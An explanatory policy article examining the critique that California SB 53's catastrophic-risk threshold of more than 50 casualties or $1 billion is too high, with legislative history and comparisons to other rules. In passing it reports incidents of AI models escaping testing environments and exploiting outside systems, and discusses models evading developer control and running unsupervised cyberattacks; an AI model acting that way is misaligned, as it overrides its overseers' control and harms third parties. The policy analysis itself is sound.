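# The critique that California SB 53's catastrophic-risk bar of 50 casualties or $1 billion is too high

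## What does SB 53 count as a catastrophic risk?

SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Critics argue that this threshold is too high because it excludes most of the harm that AI does and discourages warnings about smaller disasters.

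Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then asked a group of experts for a policy framework. Wiener based SB 53 on their report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), it is still the only California statute that puts safety duties on the leading AI companies; two other acts set up voluntary audits and a register of auditors. On November 18, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor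 of California, 2026) announced "next steps" towards mandatory safety standards.

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, which also had, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. When Newsom signed the bill, the San Francisco Public Press named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI as companies subject to it.

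### The definition, condition by condition

The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk in one long sentence, and nearly every clause narrows the definition.

The definition starts with a "foreseeable and material risk", so the term can apply before anyone is harmed. The act sets no probability for "material" or time horizon for "foreseeable", so the developer makes the initial judgement.

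The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, which is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. This covers risks from an unreleased model that only the company's own engineers use, and from model weights (the numbers that training produces) stored on a server that a thief might break into. The developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm but need not be its only cause, so a risk can count even if a terrorist would carry out the attack.

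The harm must also exceed either 50 deaths and serious injuries combined or $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". A chemical release that left 51 people with severe lung damage but killed nobody would meet the first threshold, although the act does not define "serious injury". Property can be tangible or intangible, so stolen funds would count and destroyed data plausibly would too. A fall in a company's share price would not, because a separate section excludes lost equity value.

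All of that harm must arise from "a single incident", which the law also doesn't define. One release of a pathogen clearly counts as a single incident, while harm to 51 people in separate chatbot conversations over a year clearly does not. The text gives no rule for harder cases, such as a computer worm that spreads through hospitals in several countries for three weeks.

Finally, the incident must involve the model in one of these kinds of listed conduct:

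- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 counts a model's help with a weapons plot even if a human is fully in charge, but it excludes a cyberattack that humans direct unless the model also evades its developer's or user's control. Without that loss of control, a gang could direct a model step by step through an attack on a water utility and the attack would fall outside the definition however much damage it did. Lowering the harm bar would not change that.

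The act also excludes risks from information that anyone can get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, but this adds little because the main definition already requires a material contribution. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the exemptions for public information, federal activity and equity losses among late changes made in response to the bill's opponents. The same round of changes merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, which is probably why one sentence now contains both a casualty figure and a list of model behaviours.

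### Every condition has to hold at once

The phrase "any of the following" in the definition applies only to the listed conduct. A risk must involve at least one item on that list, meet the harm bar, and arise from a single incident. In each of the following invented cases, a developer could foresee the event and a frontier model materially contributes to it.

| Event | Catastrophic risk? | Reason |
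|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a nerve agent, and one release seriously injures 60 people | Yes | All conditions hold |
| The same help leads to a release that kills 12 people and injures nobody else | No | Below the harm bar |
| A model acting without supervision steals $1.2 billion from a bank in one operation | Yes | All conditions hold |
| A model acting without supervision takes the same sum through thousands of unrelated scams | Probably not | No single incident |
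| A model's wrong dosing advice in a hospital system kills 80 patients in one day | No | No listed conduct |

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, correctly explains that the deaths, injuries or damage must come from a single incident related to one of the behaviours the law lists. Two widely available summaries get this wrong: the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and *SB 53*, from the Wharton business school's Accountable AI Lab. Both present the casualty and damage figures as an alternative to weapons help, unsupervised crime and evasion of control, joining all of them in one list with "or". On that reading, a model that evaded its user's control for a minute and hurt nobody would pose a catastrophic risk, as would weapons help that injured three people, so the law would have hardly any minimum level of harm to criticise. Both summaries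 also write "$1 billion in damages", which is looser than the statute's damage to or loss of property, and put the casualty threshold at 50 or more, when the statute requires more than 50.

Critics who use the common shorthand "50 deaths" overstate the bar California enacted, which also counts serious injuries. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used the same shorthand in the synopsis of its analysis, a page before giving the full definition. The difference is large in practice, since many attacks and accidents injure far more people than they kill.

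### What depends on the definition

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines what companies must examine and disclose. The law does not forbid them from releasing a model that poses such a risk.

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the thresholds at which the company would judge a model capable of posing such a risk, the safeguards it would apply, and its use of outside assessors. The company sets the thresholds itself and may use several tiers, so it can consider harms well below 50 casualties, though the act does not require it to.

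When a large frontier developer releases a new frontier model, its transparency report must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Smaller frontier developers only have to report basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also send the California Office of Emergency Services (OES) summaries, every three months by default, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, though statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

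Two other parts of the act depend only partly on the term. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to OES, and only some kinds of incident are defined by catastrophic risk; for others, the harm threshold is a single death or bodily injury. Whistleblower protection covers disclosures about breaches of the act as well as dangers from a catastrophic risk. The whistleblower chapter, in the Labor Code, repeats the definition but replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model". An employee of a frontier developer can therefore raise a catastrophic risk from one of its smaller models, even though the developer's framework need not mention that model.

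SB 53 also overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A narrow definition of catastrophic risk therefore limits which local rules the law overrides, as well as the duties it places on developers.

Wharton describes SB 53's approach as *ex ante*, meaning that it aims to reduce the chance of disaster, whereas a liability law provides redress afterwards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes the law's aim as generating evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. The harm bar therefore does not determine who may sue or receive compensation. If an AI system injures ten people, SB 53 gives them no new claim, but the act states that it does not limit any rights or remedies under existing law.

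### Does the law price a life at $20,000?

The day after SB 53 was signed, the San Francisco Public Press described $1 million as the maximum penalty for causing a mass-casualty event, divided that by 50, and arrived at $20,000 per life.

Under the text that AGORA reproduces, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. A company that never published a framework could owe up to $1 million even if nobody was hurt. The section does not list causing casualties as a violation. If a company wrote and followed its framework, made its disclosures honestly and reported on time, it would owe nothing under this section even if its model contributed to 60 deaths. Any payment to the victims' families would have to come through other law.

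Dividing the penalty cap by 50 people is also flawed as a calculation. The cap applies per violation, so a company that concealed an incident, lied about the risk and ignored its framework could face three penalties. All 50 people may have been injured rather than killed. The result would also shrink as the disaster grew, to $200 per person for 5,000 victims, because the cap doesn't depend on the number of victims.

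A fair complaint behind the critique is that the maximum fine is too small. The Assembly committee's analysis confirms that late amendments cut it from $10 million to $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that can face the penalty, and a far smaller share for Google. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the penalty section does not cover smaller frontier developers even when they break duties that apply to them. These are reasons to think that SB 53 enforces its duties weakly, but they would apply equally if the harm bar were five people.

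### The compute threshold is a separate gate

In the main part of the act, only a frontier model can pose a "catastrophic risk", and a frontier model must be trained with more than 10^26 operations. That count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model at or under the threshold does not qualify, however many people it could kill.

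In 2025 the line of 10^26 operations looked like a reasonable proxy for the most capable systems, but it looks worse now. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer operations than that. His count includes the training that follows the first, most expensive run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification on Twitter. If so, Kaplan's count is roughly comparable to the statute's measure of training compute.

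The law still covers Anthropic. One model above the compute threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and "most" implies that some Claude models are above it. But the framework and mandatory incident reports only have to cover frontier models, and a transparency report is due only when a company releases one. For foundation models below the threshold, the act only encourages incident reports. So a good part of Anthropic's 2026 output, some of it at the leading edge, seems to fall outside the mandatory disclosures, and anything the company publishes about those models is voluntary. A rival that trained efficiently enough to keep all its models below the threshold would have none of these duties.

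The size of the gap is unclear, partly because "most" does not identify the models. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov, an outsider, guessed that Anthropic's strongest lines, Mythos and Fable, are above the threshold and that several Opus models are below it. One company's disclosure also does not show where the models of OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI fall. The statute leaves some accounting questions open too, such as whether a small model's total should include the computing that went into a larger model whose outputs it learned from.

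Ziosi and colleagues list which companies the law should cover among the choices California still faces. The legislature expected this coverage to need adjusting, and it required the Department of Technology to recommend any updates to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The definition of catastrophic risk is not on the department's list, so its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion have no scheduled review.

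## Where did the numbers come from, and how do other rules compare?

SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, had no casualty figure. Its "critical harms" included the use of weapons of mass destruction "in a manner that results in mass casualties", a phrase quoted in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, but the bill never defined mass casualties. It set a damage threshold of $500 million for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and for crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight.

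SB 53 included a casualty figure by March 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2025 analysis, the bill set the bar for a "critical risk" at more than 100 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The bill then protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, but did not require safety plans or incident reports, so the bar at first determined only which employee warnings the law would protect. On July 8 Wiener added the disclosure duties and applied the same two figures to them, under the new name "catastrophic risk". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the July version's "high threshold" would capture "only the most dire situations".

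The Assembly appears to have cut the threshold from 100 people to 50 in July 2025. The committee's analysis for its July 16 hearing already contains marked-up text replacing 100 with 50, and the bill history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the Assembly amended the bill the next day. By August 21 a trade association was quoting "more than 50 people" to legislators. The San Francisco Public Press dates the cut to September 5, when the Assembly made its last amendments.

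In July the committee mostly strengthened the bill, adding independent audits and a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent dangers. The September amendments, which followed talks with the governor's office and technology companies, mostly weakened it. Because the lower casualty figure was already in the bill by then, it is hard to present it as a concession the companies made in exchange for the September cuts.

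### "We had to pick a number"

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, challenged the figure of 100 at a hearing. She told Wiener that they were both Jewish and believed every life is sacred, then said, "I don't know where you'd get a hundred? That seems like a lot." The Public Press gives no date for the exchange, but she probably spoke no later than July 16, since her committee's amendments lowered the figure that day. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, later told the newspaper, "We had to pick a number," and added that the state needed AI developers to grasp what a major safety failure could lead to.

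The committee's July analysis explains the larger amendments at length but gives no reason for the change from 100 people to 50, which appears only in the marked-up text. The analysis does tie the definition to advice from Newsom's expert group, which told policymakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed. That advice helps explain the listed conduct, since a search engine doesn't give expert help with a nerve agent, but it doesn't explain why the threshold is 50 people, or why it was 100. There is even less explanation for the $1 billion figure, which is double the amount in SB 1047 and which nobody seems to have questioned.

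An arbitrary number isn't necessarily a bad one. Speed limits are arbitrary within a range, and a law that depends on the size of a disaster has to draw its line somewhere. But Mebust's answer weakens one possible defence of the bar, that somebody calculated 50 as the point where AI harm becomes a different kind of problem. Neither 50 nor the 10 or 20 that some critics prefer is based on a calculation.

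### Did the definition get wider or narrower?

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill again in September. Its two analyses show the definition before the cut to 50 and the one that became law.

| Element | July 8, 2025 | September 5, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 | Wider |
| Financial harm | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, not counting lost equity value | Slightly narrower |
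| How the harms must be connected | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident | Narrower |
| Weapons | Expert-level help | Expert-level help | None |
| Cyberattacks | Conducting or assisting one | Carrying one out with no meaningful human oversight | Narrower |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or any serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight | Narrower |
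| Loss of control | Evading developer or user | Evading developer or user | None |
| Models | Any foundation model of a large developer | Only models above 10^26 operations, except in the whistleblower chapter | Narrower |
| Publicly available information | Not excluded | Excluded | Narrower |

The July and enacted versions each cover some harms that the other does not. Suppose a model gives expert help with a chemical weapon and one release injures 75 people. That risk fell below the July threshold but meets the enacted one. If a criminal gang uses a model to plan and run an attack on a hospital network and 300 patients die, the July text covered the model's assistance, but the enacted text does not unless the model also escaped its developer's or user's control. A model that stole $1.2 billion through a year of linked frauds would have met the July test as a "scheme", but probably fails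 the enacted text's single-incident rule.

On balance, the definition became narrower. The lower casualty figure adds disasters that hurt between 51 and 100 people and do less than $1 billion in damage, but the deletions remove human-directed cyberattacks of every size and harm that builds up over a campaign.

The effect on a developer's testing supports the same conclusion. A company that checks whether its model can help a novice make a nerve agent runs much the same tests whether the bar is 50 or 100 casualties, because no laboratory evaluation can distinguish a future attack with 75 victims from one with 150. Removing assistance with cyberattacks from the definition changes what the tests must cover. A company can now satisfy the definition without including people who use AI to carry out cyberattacks in its catastrophic risk assessment, though it may choose to test for them anyway.

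### The complaint from industry: too broad

While critics were calling the bar too high, trade groups objected that the definition of catastrophic risk was too broad. In August 2025 the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, told legislators in its letter *Senate Bill 53* (2025) that the definition was "overly broad and may be indeterminable". It objected to three phrases. A developer cannot easily say in advance when a model would "materially contribute" to deaths, since many tools contribute something to most crimes. "Assist in" a cyberattack could cover a good deal of ordinary programming help, and "evade" control had no clear limit. The association argued that together these terms gave companies no measurable threshold for assessing a model.

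The September amendments met part of this complaint by removing "assist in," but they kept "materially contribute" and "evading." The association also asked whether "harm" from a catastrophic risk had to reach the bar to be reportable, and the enacted wording leaves that open.

The objection is partly fair, because nobody can measure a model's contribution to an attack that hasn't happened, and two careful companies could reach different answers about the same model. But SB 53 lets each developer define its own capability thresholds and penalises it for failing to follow its published framework, not for setting those thresholds in the wrong place. The vagueness would be a much heavier burden in a law that banned releases. It is also a separate issue from the size of the casualty and dollar figures. The Business Software Alliance quoted the figure of 50 and did not ask for a higher one, which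 suggests that halving the earlier figure had placed little extra burden on the companies.

SB 1047 drew a similar complaint. A coalition letter published by the trade group CCIA (2024) said that the bill defined critical harms so broadly that it covered automated phishing campaigns. Only a campaign that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage would have counted, so including phishing was more reasonable than it sounded. Under SB 53, such a campaign would need to cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident, a test that thousands of separate thefts would be unlikely to meet.

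In a joint letter in September, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet argued that the bill covered too few companies, because small firms could build models as dangerous as those of large developers. They named the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. They also asked for a "brightline threshold" for what whistleblowers may report. The harm bar is the closest thing to a bright line in the definition of catastrophic risk, since terms such as "material" and "serious injury" are much less exact.

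### What similar numbers do in other rules

A harm bar is hard to judge without knowing what it triggers, because laws can use the same number to determine what a company must study, what it must report, or whether it may release a model.

New York's RAISE Act is the law most similar to SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage. It also prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm, which SB 53 never did. Companies would have had to report a safety incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so a near miss could count. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that dropped the deployment ban and brought the act close to California's law,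 including its threshold of more than 50 people.

*Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes rules for the US federal government to adopt. The main text refers only to "significant death, injury, or damage", but a footnote recommends a definition in line with SB 53's. SB 53 regulates Anthropic, and Anthropic supported its passage, so the company's endorsement shows that a regulated company can accept the bar but is not independent evidence that the bar is right.

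OpenAI and the European Union use very different thresholds for harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, its policy for dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes one that causes a single death.

| Rule | Level of harm | What it triggers |
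|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | Mass casualties, with no number, or at least $500 million | A ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk, plus safety duties |
| SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | Risk assessment and disclosure, some incident reports, some whistleblower protection |
| RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion | Safety plans, incident reports and a ban on deploying models with an unreasonable risk |
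| RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | Safety frameworks, disclosure and some incident reports |
| Anthropic's proposal (June 2026) | SB 53's definition recommended | Testing, disclosure, outside evaluation and possibly a block on deployment |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | One death or serious harm to one person's health, among other effects | An incident report |
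| OpenAI's "severe harm" (2025) | Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | The company's choice of capabilities to test and guard against |

Comparing California's 50 people with the EU's single death mixes a planning threshold with a reporting trigger. The EU's "serious incident" corresponds to SB 53's "critical safety incident", and some kinds of those also require only one death or injury. For planning, the AI Act relies on "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models, and it defines that risk without a casualty figure. A law can therefore require companies to study large-scale danger without setting a number of victims.

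OpenAI's bar, by contrast, is at least dozens of times higher than California's in people and over a hundred times higher in money. SB 53 therefore requires the company to consider disasters far smaller than those its own policy was written around. California did more than copy the companies' own thresholds into law, but that doesn't make 50 a low figure, because a company's priorities don't determine what the public should tolerate.

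SB 1047 could have stopped a release and set its damage threshold at $500 million, while SB 53 mainly requires disclosure and set its threshold at $1 billion. One would expect the reverse, because lighter duties make a lower threshold easier to justify.

Anthropic's proposal lists "offensive cyber operations" among the risks that developers must test for and does not require that the model act alone, but the SB 53 definition in its footnote leaves out attacks that humans direct. A legislature that adopted both would need to say which one governs. The definition would matter more than it does in California, because one of Anthropic's options would let a government agency seek a ban on further deployments if an evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

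### How California could change the bar

Changing the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion requires a new act of the Legislature. The Department of Technology's yearly review covers only the definitions of which models and developers the law regulates. The department must consider standards elsewhere when it reviews those definitions, and consult academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies. It may propose criteria based on what models can do instead of how much computing went into them.

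Even on those subjects the department can only advise. The July version would have let the Attorney General rewrite the definition of a large developer by regulation. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener told the committee in September that the Attorney General would lose that authority and the department would instead recommend changes to the Legislature. That authority never covered the definition of catastrophic risk, so both versions fixed the harm bar in statute. The department can comment on the bar in its report, but the act doesn't require it to.

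SB 53 lets OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative way to comply with the state's incident reporting rules, provided that it is at least as strict and is meant to address catastrophic risk. A federal rule with a lower trigger could therefore govern some reporting without a vote by the California legislature, but it would not change SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

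A bill to lower the bar would be short, but it would have to change the definition in two places, because the whistleblower chapter in the Labor Code repeats it. Legislators could instead change only the Labor Code, which would protect warnings about smaller disasters and leave the companies' published risk assessments as they are.

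## Does the bar leave out most of the harm that AI causes now?

Critics of SB 53's scope say the law prepares for disasters that may never happen and ignores people whom AI has already hurt. This criticism predates the 50-casualty threshold. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, wrote to Wiener that SB 1047 was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes and lost jobs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supported the bill but agreed that it was too narrow, quoting her letter in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*.

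Critics of SB 53 can cite newer cases. In August 2025 a couple sued in San Francisco over the suicide of their teenage son, Adam Raine, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. They allege that the chatbot encouraged him and helped him plan his death. Global News Insight's *California's landmark frontier AI law to bring transparency* (2025), a repost of an Al Jazeera article, used the case to show what SB 53 leaves out. In September 2025 more families sued the developer of Character.AI, a companion chatbot, over teenagers' suicide and attempted suicide, according to a CNN report cited in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026).

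Other harms are more common and less deadly. The position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) lists sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift and of minors in Almendralejo, Spain. It also reports that courts and regulators have penalised opaque AI systems in housing, credit, welfare and education.

The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime, including fraud, in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats that figure as a lower bound on the true losses. The average loss per complaint was about $19,000, so a single incident would have to produce more than 50,000 such complaints to reach SB 53's $1 billion threshold. The FBI's total doesn't show how much of the crime involved AI. Nobody seems to have added up the harm AI does, so the critique's claim that the bar leaves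 out "most" of it is a judgement about which cases matter.

The critique is strongest where companies know about dangers that the public doesn't. After Raine's death, OpenAI told The New York Times that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. A developer can test for that before release, just as it can test whether a model will help someone make a nerve agent. SB 53 makes large developers publish how they handle dangers they can test for, but only if those dangers are catastrophic risks.

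### Seven cases

The table applies the definition to seven cases, assuming in each that a frontier model materially contributes to the harm and that its developer could foresee the risk. Raine's case may not meet these assumptions, since Global News Insight reports that the law does not regulate the model he used.

| Case | Real or hypothetical | What keeps it out | Would a bar of one casualty or one dollar bring it in? |
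|---|---|---|---|
| One user dies by suicide after chatbot conversations | Alleged in lawsuits | Harm bar and listed conduct | Probably not |
| Sixty users die this way in separate conversations over a year | Hypothetical | Single-incident rule and listed conduct | Probably not |
| Students use a model to make sexual deepfakes of classmates | Based on real cases | Harm bar and listed conduct | No |
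| A hiring tool rejects thousands of applicants because of their race | Hypothetical | Listed conduct, and no death, injury or property damage | No |
| A person directs a model step by step through one cyberattack that does $2 billion in damage | Hypothetical | Listed conduct | No |
| A model acting without supervision steals $200 million in one operation | Hypothetical | Harm bar | Yes |
| A model gives expert-level help with a chemical weapon, and one attack seriously injures 40 people | Hypothetical | Harm bar | Yes |

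Some of these answers are open to argument. California treats deliberately encouraging a suicide as a separate felony, which is not on SB 53's list, but a lawyer might argue that a chatbot which talks a user into suicide has done something that would be murder if a human did it. The lawyer might also say that a model has evaded its developer's control if its safeguards fade in a long conversation. That would stretch the word "evading", which suggests getting around a control that still works. The answer for deepfakes would change if the model itself, unsupervised, threatened to publish the images unless the victim paid. That would be extortion, which is on the list, and a single payment would be enough to meet a one-dollar bar.

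The cyberattack is the hardest case to classify. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal think tank, treats every cyberattack that a human directs as outside the definition. But the statute refers to "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and someone who gives an AI agent one instruction and leaves it to run has directed an attack without overseeing it. As agents work for longer on their own, more attacks will happen this way, so the definition may cover more than LawAI suggests.

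Only the last two cases are excluded by the number alone. Lowering the bar to one casualty would also mean that the single-incident rule excluded almost no deaths, because each death would be an incident large enough to count. The sixty suicides would still not count, because what the chatbot did isn't among the conduct the law lists.

Other rules in California and the EU also excluded harms mainly through their choice of which dangers to list. SB 1047 had no casualty figure, yet Lofgren made the same complaint about it. The EU's AI Act also defines systemic risk without a casualty figure, but *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticises the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models for sidelining discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights.

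The height of the bar does matter for one growing class of present harm, which is AI models breaking into outside systems. In November 2026 the Governor of California cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists both unsupervised cyberattacks and escapes from control, so a one-dollar bar would cover the risk of even a small break-in that damaged property. Under the current bar, a developer has to treat such an incident as a sign of catastrophic risk only if it indicates a risk of much greater harm.

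### Forty-nine certain deaths

The harm bar measures only how severe an incident would be, and the act never says how likely a "material" risk has to be.

Suppose a developer knew that releasing a model would lead to one chemical attack that killed 49 people and injured nobody else. That risk falls outside the act's definition of catastrophic risk. Now suppose a second model carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that killed 10,000 people. Its expected death toll is 10 (10,000 × 0.001), about a fifth of the first model's, yet the second risk is catastrophic under the act if a 0.1% chance counts as material.

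The example is a little unfair to SB 53, because no developer can foresee an exact death toll. If the toll followed a Poisson distribution (which describes counts of independent random events) with an average of 49, it would exceed 50 about 40% of the time, which is surely a material risk. The tolls of real attacks vary far more than that, so a company that expected an attack with 30 or 40 victims would be rash to leave it out of its assessment.

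There are also reasons to give larger harms extra weight. An attack with 10,000 victims would overwhelm hospitals that could treat the victims of many smaller attacks, and it might spread or provoke a war. But SB 53 treats all risks above its threshold the same, whether they threaten 51 people or 5 million.

### Would expected harm make a better threshold?

Anterola and colleagues proposed in July 2026 that thresholds for misuse should rest on expected harm. For each way of attacking, they multiply three quantities:

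$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from a successful attempt. They calculate this with and without AI and add up the differences across all methods of attack. They then scale the result by how freely the developer releases the model, since releasing it to a few vetted customers creates less exposure than releasing it to the general public.

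In an invented example, criminals attempt a certain fraud 10,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $2 million, for a total of $200 million. If AI doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 2%, the total rises to $800 million, of which AI added $600 million. Each fraud is far below SB 53's bar, but the method counts them all, including those that people direct.

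For cybercrime, the calculation gives $67.9 billion a year in added harm from public access to a model about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Roughly 73% of that comes from phishing and other cheap, high-volume crime. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring the added harm below $1 billion a year.

These numbers are very uncertain. The model starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion), and every dollar figure scales with it. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the other inputs themselves and describe them as illustrations. They also set the benefit of AI to defenders at zero, although they think defensive AI is most mature against the commodity crime that dominates their total. Even if defenders cancelled out all of that crime, $18.25 billion a year would remain.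 They firmly defend a narrower conclusion, that across the whole range, public access adds more than $1 billion in expected harm a year.

The paper's $1 billion is an annual total over many attacks, while SB 53 counts damage from one incident, a difference the paper acknowledges. The paper found too little evidence to set a threshold for biological weapons, one of the domains where a casualty figure matters most.

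Their proposed trigger for cyber safeguards applies when a model can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network, regardless of the dollar calculation. Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. An auditor can repeat such a test, whereas a company and a regulator could argue for years about N, P and h. Expected harm is useful for deciding which dangers deserve attention, but it isn't ready to replace a number in a statute. This version also wouldn't cover suicides, deepfakes or biased hiring, because it deals only with cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research.

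### "Never intended to cover the field"

Wiener answered the scope critique before Newsom signed the bill. In a TechCrunch interview on September 23, 2025, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* (Zeff, 2025), he named discrimination, job loss, deepfakes and scams as real risks that other bills addressed. He said SB 53 "was never intended to cover the field". He made much the same point in February 2026 in Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption* (2026), adding that lawmakers should never say they were done.

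Some outside analysts also defend the narrow scope, as in Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says the thresholds for computing power and revenue are meant to regulate only systems that pose "society-level risks" without burdening everyone else.

Whether "other bills" is a good answer depends on what those bills do. The closest match to the lawsuits is SB 243, which Newsom also signed in 2025 and which applies no matter how few people a chatbot harms. It requires companies to tell users that an AI companion isn't real and to have a protocol for offering resources about suicide and self-harm, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025*. The law also bars exposing minors to sexual content and requires an annual report related to mental health, according to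 DeepLearning.AI's *The U.S.'s biggest state by population and economy*.

SB 243 partly answers the claim that California ignores chatbot deaths. OpenAI said it already trained its models to direct users to helplines, but it admitted that safeguards could fade over a long conversation. A company can therefore have a protocol on paper that fails in the third month of use. The law is also aimed at companion chatbots, while Raine used ChatGPT, a general assistant, so whether it covers a case like his depends on what counts as a companion. Bauer-Kahan's stricter bill on children's chatbots failed in 2025. Axios' *Inside California's upcoming year in AI* (2026) reported in January that she planned another "along the same lines".

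California's record on the other harms is mixed. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* counts more than a dozen other AI bills that Newsom "signed or vetoed" in 2025, on subjects including automated decisions, privacy and deepfakes, but the vetoed bills protect nobody. The governor now says that state laws address "nearly every major area of AI policy", and lists chatbots, deepfakes, fraud and workers among them. He is describing his own record, however, and a law can address an area without doing much about it. His list doesn't name discrimination, although general civil rights law still applies to an employer that uses a biased tool.

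Wiener's reply works best for harms unlike those SB 53 lists, but it doesn't explain the last three rows of the table. A $2 billion cyberattack is a catastrophe by the law's own measure of damage, and a chemical attack that injures 40 people is the same kind of event as one that injures 60. Criminal law can punish the people behind the cyberattack and the smaller chemical attack, but SB 243 covers neither event, and SB 53 does not require the developer to assess the risk of either.

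In November 2026, the Governor of California published proposals that might narrow that gap. They include baseline state standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout a model's development, and wider incident reporting. But standards written only around catastrophe would still leave out most of the harms in the table.

### Why write rules for disasters first?

A better defence of SB 53's priorities is that courts can act only after someone is hurt. For a common harm, this can work, though slowly, because a ruling in one family's lawsuit can lead other companies to change their products. A rare disaster may give courts no earlier case to learn from, and it may be too large for any company to pay for. If a firm with $50 billion in assets contributes to a disaster that costs $500 billion, victims can recover at most a tenth of the loss from the firm, so the threat of a lawsuit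 gives it too little reason to be careful beforehand.

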